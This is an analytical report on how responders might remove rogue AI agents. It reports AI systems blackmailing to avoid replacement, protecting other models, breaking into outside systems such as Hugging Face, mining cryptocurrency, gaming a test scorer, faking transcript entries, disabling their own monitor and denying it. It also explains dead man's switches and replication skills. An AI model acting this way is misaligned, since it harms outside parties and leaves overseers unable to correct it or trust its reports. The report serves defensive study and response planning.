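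In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They argue that in many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and report something sinister when it wavers between them. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. They want researchers to include harmless controls like this. They also question whether a model's written reasoning reveals why it acted, and this doubt weakens the evidence from the private log.

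Summerfield and colleagues also warn against relying on anecdotes. In one famous example, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to persuade a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

These are strong objections to using the tests to predict how often models will lie in ordinary work, but they matter less once a rogue agent is operating. Its harness might contain a prompt much like Apollo's, and responders would have to deal with a false denial whether the model was pursuing its own goal or following an instruction too literally.

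Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* repeated the tests on newer models and found higher average rates of scheming, with large differences between tasks. In one run, an early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal commitment with fake signatures, drafted a false press release and made hidden backups. The plan would probably have failed even in the artificial test environment, because the model had set up part of it incorrectly. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one without a prompt pushing it to pursue its goal at all costs, but showed no significant change with one.

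Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived less often than its predecessor o3, but would still send falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, which lists its findings by model, in November 2025 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes denied its previous actions, and in March 2026 GPT-5.4 showed low rates of covert deception. In July, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

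Training can reduce deception, at least in tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* measured "covert actions", which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. After training, the rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to mention that they might be in a test, which probably explains part of the improvement.

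Test awareness makes all the recent low rates hard to interpret. Newer models in Apollo's copying scenario regularly checked the size of the weight files, and at first noticed that these were far too small to contain a model. Apollo Research reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

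Deception has also occurred outside invented scenarios. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor during an internal coding job in October 2026, then denied it. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. A later section covers the fake identities they used.

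Responders who use AI models to check a takedown also face the risk that one model will cover for another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model although nobody had given it that goal. Their methods included making deliberate errors and disabling shutdown processes. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that the models may be imitating human behaviour or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

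The US practices recommend cross-checks by models from outside the suspect model's family. These checks would help if models protected only their close relatives, but might not if they also protected unrelated models. If a provider asks an AI assistant to confirm that a rogue copy has stopped, the provider should therefore also have a person check the machine's power, traffic and billing records.

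## Threats and dead man's switches

A person who checks those records can confirm that a copy has stopped, but stopping it may have triggered a response. In the dentist's case, the agent could threaten to publish the patients' records if anyone interfered with its servers. The provider could still remove every copy it had found, but it might decide not to because of the threat.

A surviving copy would have to choose to carry out such a threat, whereas a dead man's switch acts automatically when an expected signal stops, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of a handle. Even without a threat or switch, a takedown can harm people if they depend on the machines that responders want to turn off.

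| What makes removal costly | What has to happen for the harm to follow | How responders can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A threat carried out by choice | A surviving copy or a human helper decides to act | Find the remaining copies, protect whatever they threaten |
| A dead man's switch | The expected signal stops | Find and disarm the switch, back up whatever it would destroy |
| Other people's dependence on the machines | The machines stop | Prepare a replacement first |

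### Why strategists wanted automatic retaliation

A threat is hard to believe if the system would have to choose to carry it out after it had already lost. If responders remove every copy but one, publishing the patient records it threatened to release would not get the last copy its servers back, and it would give investigators a new lead. Responders who realise this may ignore the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in ordinary bargaining and in nuclear strategy. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. If a driver approaching a junction visibly cannot brake, the other driver has to give way. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) includes a chapter on threats that leave something to chance. The side making the threat does not fully control whether the harm follows, so the threat can be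 believable even if nobody would choose to carry it out.

Soviet planners had a similar problem, because a nuclear strike might kill everyone with the authority to order a counterattack, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike first. Their Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. If its sensors detect the light, radiation, pressure and ground shocks of a nuclear attack, it can transmit launch orders to missiles even after the commanders are dead. Most accounts describe it as normally switched off and meant to be turned on in a crisis, which lowers the risk of an accident. But a dead man's switch can only deter enemies who know it exists, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret.

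The timing of a threat matters too. *Credible commitments* distinguishes deterrence, which keeps an opponent from doing something, from compellence, which gets the opponent to do something. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. An agent that made its threat before responders moved against it would need them only to do nothing. Once they had closed two of its three accounts, it would have to persuade them to stop before they closed the third, or even to reopen the first two. According to *Credible commitments*, promises are better suited to compellence in practice, but responders have little reason to trust a rogue system's promises.

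### Deciding whether to remove the system

Let L be the expected harm from leaving the system alone, C the cost of removing it and H the harm it threatens. Let q be the chance that removal causes that harm, over and above the chance that it happens anyway. Responders should remove the system if

L > C + qH

Suppose the dentist's provider expects the agent to do £60,000 of damage to other companies if it stays. Removal would cost £20,000 in staff time and lost business, and publication of the records would do £400,000 of harm. Removal is then the better choice as long as q is below 10%, because

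(60,000 − 20,000) / 400,000 = 0.10

The provider can estimate q by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to publication. It might estimate a 50% chance that the agent has the records, a 30% chance that a copy able to publish them would survive the takedown, and a 40% chance that this copy would then choose to publish them. That makes q 6% and the right-hand side of the rule £44,000, so the provider should go ahead with the takedown.

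A dead man's switch changes the estimate because it can work without a surviving copy of the agent choosing to act. If there is a 50% chance that the agent has the records, a 40% chance that it has set up a switch beyond the responders' reach, and a 90% chance that the switch works, q is 18%. Removal would then cost £92,000 on average, and the provider should not remove the agent yet.

This doesn't justify leaving the agent alone for good. If the £60,000 is one month's damage, the agent will do more than £92,000 of damage in less than seven weeks. Waiting makes sense only if the provider uses the time to lower q, for example by looking for the switch, or H, for example by warning the patients.

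The rule also has to account for everyone's losses. The provider pays its own staff, but publication would harm the patients, and further break-ins would harm strangers. A provider worried about being sued by the patients might give in too easily, since the strangers would probably never learn that it could have stopped the agent. The provider therefore shouldn't make the decision alone.

### A switch that goes off by accident

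A missed signal looks the same to a dead man's switch whether responders shut the system down or a cable broke. An unpaid bill, an expired password or routine maintenance could also interrupt the signal. If a switch has a 1% chance of misfiring each month, the chance that it goes off within a year is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%

so leaving the system alone is not safe either.

Suppose removing the system today would have a 30% chance of setting off the same switch. The provider's options then compare as follows.

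| Plan | Chance that the switch goes off |
|---|---|
| Remove the system now | 30% |
| Leave it alone for one year | 11% |
| Leave it alone for three years | 30% |
| Wait a year, then remove it without having found the switch | 38% |
| Search for a month, cut the risk from removal to 10%, then remove it | 11% |

If the provider will eventually have to remove the system, waiting a year without searching is worse than acting at once. A month's search that makes removal safer is well worth the 1% risk of a misfire during that month, but it might not be if the system were doing serious damage while the search went on.

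Accidental triggering also lowers q, because q is the chance of harm that removal adds. If the switch has a 30% chance of going off in the year after removal and an 11% chance of going off that year even without removal, q for that year is 19%. A switch prone to accidents is therefore a weaker deterrent than a reliable one, although it is more dangerous to everyone.

A fully automatic dead man's switch has nobody to catch a false alarm before it does any harm, as people sometimes can. In September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused a Soviet early-warning system to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, didn't pass the warning up the chain of command but waited for confirmation, which never came.

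Outsiders could also set off a switch deliberately. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, lists mischief as well as false alarms among the dangers of nuclear deterrence. A rival criminal who wanted to hurt the dentist, for instance, could set off the switch by knocking the agent offline.

### Testing whether a threat is real

The provider could ask for proof that the agent has the patients' records. If the agent sends ten of them, that would show it had access to the files at some point, but not that it has a copy somewhere the provider can't reach. The practice's network logs might show whether any machine sent out enough data for a full copy. Investigators could also use the sample to work out which file it came from and when the agent read it.

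A dead man's switch is harder to prove. If the agent explains where the switch is and how it works, responders could disarm it, but if it keeps the details secret, they have no evidence beyond its claim. Setting off a small switch as a demonstration would be more convincing but would also give responders something to study.

If responders give way to every threat, a system can bluff successfully with only a plausible message, even if it has neither the records nor a switch. Responders should therefore include the chance of a bluff when they estimate q, as the provider did when it put the chance that the agent had the records at only 50%.

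Giving in may not end the threat either, because the agent would still have the records and could make the same threat the next time somebody tried to remove it. If there is a good chance that it will eventually publish them whatever the provider does, q is small and the provider has little reason to hold back from removing it.

Responders could commit in advance to ignoring threats. This would remove the reason for making them, provided that the system knew about the policy, believed it and chose its actions accordingly. But a government that had announced such a policy would face strong pressure to make an exception if a hospital's patients were in danger, and a system might reasonably expect it to do so. The policy also wouldn't disarm a switch that was already set, or deter an agent that made threats because it had been instructed to.

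The policy would probably work best when responders could survive the threat being carried out. Companies can prepare for the loss of data by keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. Nobody can take back private records once they are published, but companies can reduce the harm by storing fewer of them.

### Retaliation and dependence in earlier takedowns

The Storm botnet is a precedent for retaliation. In 2007, researchers who probed its control servers found their own internet connections flooded with traffic, in some cases for days. Outsiders could not tell whether the botnet's software launched these attacks automatically or its operators launched them by hand. Some researchers became afraid to investigate Storm, but others carried on, and by 2008 they had shown that anybody could take control of its machines. The retaliation probably slowed the research, but it didn't protect the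 botnet for long. H was small, since researchers lost their connections for a few days at most, and the attacks also confirmed to them that they had found something important.

The DNSChanger malware was hard to take down without disrupting its victims, even though its operators made no threat. It changed the settings that determine which server a computer uses to look up a website's numerical address, so that its Estonian operators could insert their own advertisements. It infected more than four million computers at its peak and earned the operators at least $14 million. The FBI raided the operation on 8 November 2011. Switching off the operators' servers would have left the infected computers unable to find most websites, so a US court authorised clean replacement servers. These ran until 9 July 2012, four months beyond the original deadline, because so many computers were still infected.

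This dependence, a side effect of an advertising fraud, delayed the end of the takedown by eight months but did not keep the operators in business, because the replacement servers returned correct answers. A rogue AI agent might create a similar dependence by taking over a company's bookings or payroll. If stopping the agent at once would cost the company £80,000 in lost business, while leaving it in place for two weeks would do £30,000 of harm and a replacement would cost £10,000, responders should spend the two weeks preparing the replacement.

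Dead man's switches have also appeared in recent malware. In May 2026, a worm spread through npm, a public library of software packages. According to Akamai, it left a program running on the victim's machine that used a stolen access token, which works much like a password. If anyone revoked the token, the program immediately deleted everything in the victim's home directory, where a user's own files are kept. An earlier worm in the same family tried to delete that folder if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, according to Datadog Security Labs.

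Responders normally revoke stolen credentials as one of their first steps, so the switch would harm those who followed standard advice. A bulletin by Borecraft (2026) advises them to find and disarm the program before revoking any tokens. For another outbreak of the same family, SANS Internet Storm Center offers a tool that checks a machine for the switch and recommends rebuilding infected machines instead of cleaning them.

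Before analysts found this switch, it could destroy files but could not deter anyone. After they published their findings, responders had a reason to move more slowly, but they also knew what to look for. Recent backups would limit the harm to a day's lost work or less. The provider in the dentist's case could also freeze the server from outside, which would stop any program on it from deleting anything. Freezing the server would not help against a switch running on somebody else's machine.

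### Would an AI system make threats?

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments in which AI models threatened people to avoid replacement. A model played Alex, an agent that managed e-mail at a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the company's messages that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and intended to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. It could send e-mails without anyone's approval.

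In an Anthropic test of 16 models, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an affair in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic then repeated the test without giving the models a goal. In this version, the model read company e-mails saying that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better.

| Model | Blackmail with a conflict of goals and a planned replacement | Blackmail with a planned replacement only |
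|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% |

The columns show that different conditions triggered blackmail in different models. GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when it had a goal to protect, while most of Claude Opus 4's blackmail persisted without one. No model blackmailed Johnson with neither a conflict nor a planned replacement. Summerfield and colleagues want such studies to include this kind of control. Direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

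Some models misused the secret without making a threat. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once e-mailed Johnson's wife, posing as an automated security system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told every employee about the affair. Revealing the affair might have distracted or discredited Johnson, but it gave up the leverage, since he could no longer keep it secret by backing down.

The blackmail also had a weakness. Claude Opus 4 wrote that people would receive documents about the affair if Johnson went through with the shutdown. A wiped model can't send e-mail, so it would have had to send the documents before the deadline or arrange for something else to send them afterwards. Johnson could have shut it down early, before it had done either. The experiment measured how often models made the threat, but no real person had to decide whether to give in.

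### How much do the blackmail rates mean?

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model no acceptable alternative. Other employees had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, as saying he went through hundreds of prompts. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team telling a journalist that the purpose was to have "visceral" results to describe to policymakers.

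These facts mean the 96% figure can't be used as an estimate for ordinary work, but they don't explain the results for other developers' models, since nobody had adjusted the prompts for those models. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi took the results as confirmation that the problem was not unique to Claude.

Critics also argued that a model might recognise the story as a thought experiment designed to make blackmail look attractive. Anthropic tested a version of this idea by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic infers that tests may underestimate the problem. But the blackmail in these two groups comes to only 16% of all runs, and the model gave no verdict in another 13.8%, so the overall rate was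 at most about 30%. Thinking about whether the situation was real seems to have made blackmail much rarer, whatever the model concluded.

Members of the research team replied that they would not want Claude to blackmail anyone even in an artificial situation. That is a fair standard for a developer, but responders need to know what an agent would do in a real situation. The best evidence on that came from a critic, who removed the implausible details from the scenario one by one and never reached a version in which Claude Opus 4 consistently behaved well.

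### Newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, with no blackmail. Training a model on good behaviour in very similar situations worked surprisingly badly, reducing misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included the model's reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of this material resembled the test.

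The perfect scores are less reassuring because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. According to a passage from the model's safety report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic therefore did not trust its behaviour in these scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency, and decided not to publish full results.

Newer models from other developers have also done well on the old scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated it 24 times, using two Claude models, an OpenAI model and an xAI model, and found no blackmail. The study suggests that developers have trained their models to refuse these well-known scenarios. With only 24 runs, the average blackmail rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. In at least half the runs, the model reached its length limit before stating a final decision, though its reasoning up to that point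 rejected blackmail.

Models that pass the old test may still coerce people in other settings. In simulations described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The user suggested the blackmail, but a rogue agent may also have a user, or a prompt left by a former user. Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. They interpret this as an attempt to change his mind. Nobody was trying to remove the agent, and it published the attack without first threatening to do so.

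None of these experiments tested automatic retaliation. The models could threaten to release information, but nobody measured whether they would set up a switch to release it after their removal, keep that switch working, or tell people about it. A low rate of blackmail would not rule out this kind of retaliation, because a switch is ordinary software. Once armed, it goes off when triggered, regardless of what the model would have chosen at the time, and a person could have written it, as people did for the npm worms.

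Responders could test how they handle dead man's switches without giving an AI system anything dangerous. A team could hide a switch that deletes dummy files on an isolated network, and tell only some groups of responders about it. Comparing the groups would show how often standard procedures set off the switch, and how much longer a takedown takes when responders know about it.

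## How the incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit the definitions

No threat or dead man's switch has come to light in the main incidents of 2025 and 2026 in which AI agents acted without permission on real systems. The agents broke into companies, gathered credentials and hid some of their activity, mostly to carry out tasks that somebody had given them. To resist removal, an agent would have had to try to keep running, or to get back in, after responders acted against it.

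All of these agents were caught, so we can't tell from the incidents how often agents hide successfully. The incidents are also only a selection. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens across all the major AI companies.

### Mining, break-ins and false names

In 2025, researchers at Alibaba were training an agent called ROME when a firewall raised alerts about the training servers. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts came when the agent was running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had opened a tunnel from a server to an outside machine and used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

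Both acts could have supported resupply, since a tunnel can bypass a firewall and mining uses computing power to earn money. But the researchers reported nothing to suggest that ROME used either to stay in operation. They controlled the servers and could end the training run. Their main difficulty was identifying the source of the traffic, which looked like an ordinary intrusion.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Ending the evaluation would not have removed the package from those systems, so their owners had to clean them up even though they held no copy of the model. This extra clean-up is not evidence that the model was trying to survive.

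The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 5% to 14%. Some agents used fake identities. A false name can help an agent finish a task, such as by getting it past a sign-up page, but it also hinders attribution because the customer record doesn't identify a real person. The fake identities would have given these agents little protection, since the institute ran the tests and could stop them without consulting any customer record.

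### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had put every agent in its own sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

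The agents were not supposed to discuss anything with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them turned a shared software service into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and its reasoning.

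About 700 agents joined the attack. They used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login credentials that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many agents recognised that this was outside their task, but few held back. One refused to take part, and another kept exploring Hugging Face's machines but avoided deleting or restarting them. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during the test when they ran with the harness and instructions that its customers get. This preliminary figure suggests that how likely the agents were to attack depended heavily on the test conditions.

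### What were the agents after?

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit these flags, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

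An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives are hard to separate. An agent might read an earlier attempt to find an answer or to see how the scorer had judged it.

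METR's reading is more convincing, because an agent that can already calculate the answer has little reason to steal it. Either way, Hugging Face was useful to the agents only for passing a test. One of the most active organisers on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test's target programs. When other agents found no connection, the organiser seemed to lose interest in the attack.

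Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their task, so that the others could learn how the test worked. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but others persuaded it to do it. This counts against a general drive to keep running, but it doesn't rule out behaviour that sacrifices individual agents to protect the group. That could matter more to responders than whether any one agent survives.

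### How the companies found and stopped them

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI began to contain the agents involved in the attack 23 days later.

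No agent reported the attack to a person either. Wijk and colleagues' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone to other agents' misconduct, and none of them did.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked the agents out on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

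The companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's online account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Identifying the source took a week from the lock-out, even though the agents had not blamed anyone else.

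Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

### What made the agents harder to stop

| Kind of self-defence | What the agents did | Effect on responders |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Kept tools, notes and credentials on a shared board | The attack outlasted its main coordinators |
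| Concealment | Encrypted data and gave malicious code harmless descriptions | Hugging Face had to decipher the data |
| Resupply | Found new credentials and new routes to the internet | OpenAI had to clean up the same service twice |
| Deception | Faked entries in their own transcripts | Investigators could not fully trust the transcripts |
| Deterrence | None reported | None |

Neither OpenAI nor METR's investigators describe any agent copying its model's weights, so the redundancy was in what the agents had learned. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but don't know which one.

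The attack slowed but did not stop. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The remaining agents still joined Hugging Face's internal network and downloaded its code. The board probably helped, because the coordinators' posts were still available there after the coordinators had gone.

The agents' encryption gave them only modest protection. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators as saying they deciphered most of the encrypted material and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face also said it had to separate real damage from "decoy activity", but did not explain the phrase. Failed experiments by hundreds of agents might look like decoys to an investigator who could not see the agents' reasoning.

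Resupply caused more trouble. OpenAI had discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of the software service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean version, which wiped the old message board. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within minutes of midnight and had a new message board by the following afternoon.

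This did not require a surviving agent. OpenAI had started new runs of a model that it had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available, and many of the tasks were still impossible. The new agents found a different flaw in the same service. This was resupply in its effect, because it undid part of the clean-up. But it is poor evidence of resistance, since neither investigation suggests that the new agents knew about the clean-up or were trying to reverse it.

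In a similar incident on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. They could issue themselves new credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting their accounts would not have kept them out while the key still worked. Responders had to worry about files left by one model that another could use.

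The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small and obvious tests. In the reasoning they examined, agents that discussed altering transcripts wanted to fool the test's scorer, never a person. But the same method could mislead any investigator who relied on those transcripts.

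The two investigations appear to differ on the extent of the tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. They may be referring to different records, but anyone who relied on those transcripts would need to know which records were safe from alteration.

The agents made little effort to deceive people. The clearest examples of deception were misleading descriptions of malicious files, such as one that presented a code change as a temporary diagnostic test. One agent considered e-mailing a researcher for access to a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent accepted the veto.

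### Did any agent resist removal?

The published evidence contains no clear case of an AI system defending itself against takedown. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. Wijk and colleagues quote three of them. The first considered obtaining a new credential for another service but decided to wait. The second thought the system was overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover. The third told the board that the credential no longer worked.

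None of the three mentioned that people might be removing them, so their reactions are weak evidence of what an agent would do if it recognised a takedown. Earlier, one agent came closest to anticipating responders when it considered keeping a method off the board for a while, partly to avoid a "service patch". It was protecting access that it hoped to use and that nobody had yet tried to take away.

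OpenAI's final shutdown is a better test, but there is less independent evidence about it. An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By early on 20 July, they had disabled 311 parts of the software service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI does not describe any agent trying to restore these accounts or prevent the shutdown.

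METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable review of the agents' reasoning during the shutdown. Shortly before responders began stopping the tests, somebody deleted machines and storage that agents had created, and OpenAI's timeline does not identify who. If agents did it, they may have been hiding evidence or just cleaning up.

The evidence up to 13 July also has a weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it lied but could not rule it out. Its searches also looked for attempts to avoid detection, which is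 different from resisting removal.

Two other cases come closer to resistance. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals, described earlier, agents fought back against interference from other agents, not from responders. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent removed its own safety monitor and then denied doing so. This may in effect have been self-defense, but nobody was trying to remove the agent.

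Even without resistance, OpenAI took time to find every version of the model in use. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked away. Six days later, staff found another version still in use, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI controlled its own research systems and knew which models it was looking for. Responders would not have those advantages if copies were running on strangers' machines.

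## Which behaviours need abilities beyond replication

A system that can replicate may be able to put copies on strangers' machines, but keeping them there, paying for them and misleading the people who search for them take other skills. These include long-term planning, security expertise, coordination among copies, credible communication, and an accurate idea of how responders search and what would convince them. Much of the direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

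| Behaviour | What replication supplies | What else it takes | Best evidence that AI systems can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies | Nearly everything | A little planning, to avoid common-mode failure | Strong in the laboratory: a small model copied itself across four machines in a test by Air and colleagues |
| Lasting access | A copy on a new host | Security expertise, planning | Weak: models struggled to keep computing power in tests by UK AISI |
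| Resupply | More copies that can work or steal | Planning, security expertise, a way past identity checks | Mixed: OpenAI's agents regained internet access after a clean-up, but there is little evidence of agents earning money |
| Sustained concealment | Nothing, and each copy adds a risk | A model of the responders, security expertise, coordination | Weak: agents encrypted data while attacking Hugging Face, but investigators deciphered most of it |
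| Consistent deception | Nothing, and copies may contradict one another | A model of the responders, coordination, credible communication | Weak: models have invented plausible denials that server records would expose |
| Credible deterrence | A survivor that could carry out a threat | Credible communication, a model of the responders, planning | Weak: models made threats in simulations, but nobody tested whether they could arrange to carry them out after removal |

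### Why the later rows need more skill

A system that has made one copy of itself can make more with little extra effort by repeating the process, and only one copy has to survive. Avoiding common-mode failure, where a single event disables every copy, takes some planning, though it can also happen by luck. In Palisade's four-machine chain, the copies ended up with three hosting companies because the researchers had rented the machines that way.

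Keeping access and funds over time takes more than the ability to replicate. A copy has to recover from restarts, notice when a password stops working and find new money before its server rent is due. It can survive many failures, though, because if one cloud company turns it away, it can try another.

Concealment has to work every day and for every copy. Suppose there is a chance d each day that somebody notices a given copy, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices any of n copies over t days is

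P(all stay hidden) = (1 − d)ⁿᵗ

If each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day, a single copy has a 69% chance of staying hidden for a year, while the chance that ten copies all stay hidden is 2.6%. Replication therefore makes concealment harder, and responders who find one copy learn what to look for on other hosts.

Running more copies makes deception harder. If ten copies each answer questions from a different company, investigators have 45 pairs of answers to compare, and one contradiction may make them suspicious. The answers also have to match payment and login records that the system can't edit.

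Replication helps with deterrence because a surviving copy could carry out a threat. But deterrence works only if the responders believe that the system can do the threatened harm and that it will hold back if they leave it alone.

Concealment, deception and threats all have crude versions that need very little skill. A copy can hide for a while by doing almost nothing, a bluff takes one e-mail, and a dead man's switch is ordinary software. It takes skill to stay hidden or maintain a false story while somebody investigates, or to make a threat that responders still believe after checking it.

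### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench* describes four domains of skills that replication requires. AISI's researchers identified them by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes.

| Domain | Example of a task | How models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, with simulated e-mail and text-message checks | Good at buying computing power, but failed the identity check |
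| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto computing power | Install a copy that can install further copies | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled |

*RepliBench* describes a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted.

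Pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which exceeds 50% once p is above 6.7%. A model could therefore reach the 50% mark while failing more than nine attempts in ten. That is a reasonable standard for opening a cloud account, because the agent can simply try again. It is a generous one for persistence, where a failed attempt may alert the owner of the machine.

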